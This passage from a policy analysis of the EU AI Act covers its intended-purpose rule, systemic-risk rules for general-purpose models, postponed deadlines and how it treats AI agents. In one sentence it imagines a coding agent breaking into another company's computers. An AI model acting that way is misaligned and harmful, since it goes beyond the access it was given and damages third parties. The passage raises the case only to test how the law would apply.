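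The Act's reliance on intended purpose is another weakness. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections, but X's feed algorithm shifted some users' political opinions, apparently as a side effect of ranking posts. Under the draft guidelines, the algorithm would be high-risk only if X meant it to influence a vote. The ban on harmful manipulation might apply in an extreme case, but a shift of a few points in opinion doesn't seem extreme.

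The Act's rules for general-purpose models fill part of this gap. In 2023 Chan and colleagues complained that the EU's proposal depended on where people used a system, and so didn't cover the development of agentic systems that could be dangerous in many settings. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which applies the concept of *systemic risk* to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Its definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to foreseeable effects on public health and safety, so a leading language model is covered even if it only answers questions.

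This test measures hazard only indirectly because it compares a model with its rivals instead of checking whether it can do a dangerous task, such as recovering a virus. It also misses narrow programs such as MegaSyn, which could design molecules but not do a wide range of tasks. Drug design also isn't a listed high-risk use.

Much of the Act is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. There is little practical evidence yet on whether the use rule reduces harm, so the case for it rests on which systems it would cover.

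The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that the term has no legal definition and that the existing definitions cover them. This works for an agent that decides on benefits, because the use rule would cover it. It works less well for a coding agent that breaks into another company's computers. Coding isn't a listed use, so probably only the rules on the underlying model would apply.

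The experiments with tools and memory suggest that regulators should still ask how independently such a system acts. They could ask this when deciding what safeguards the system needs, after another rule has brought it within the law. The European Commission already treats autonomy partly this way, as something providers should consider when planning human oversight.
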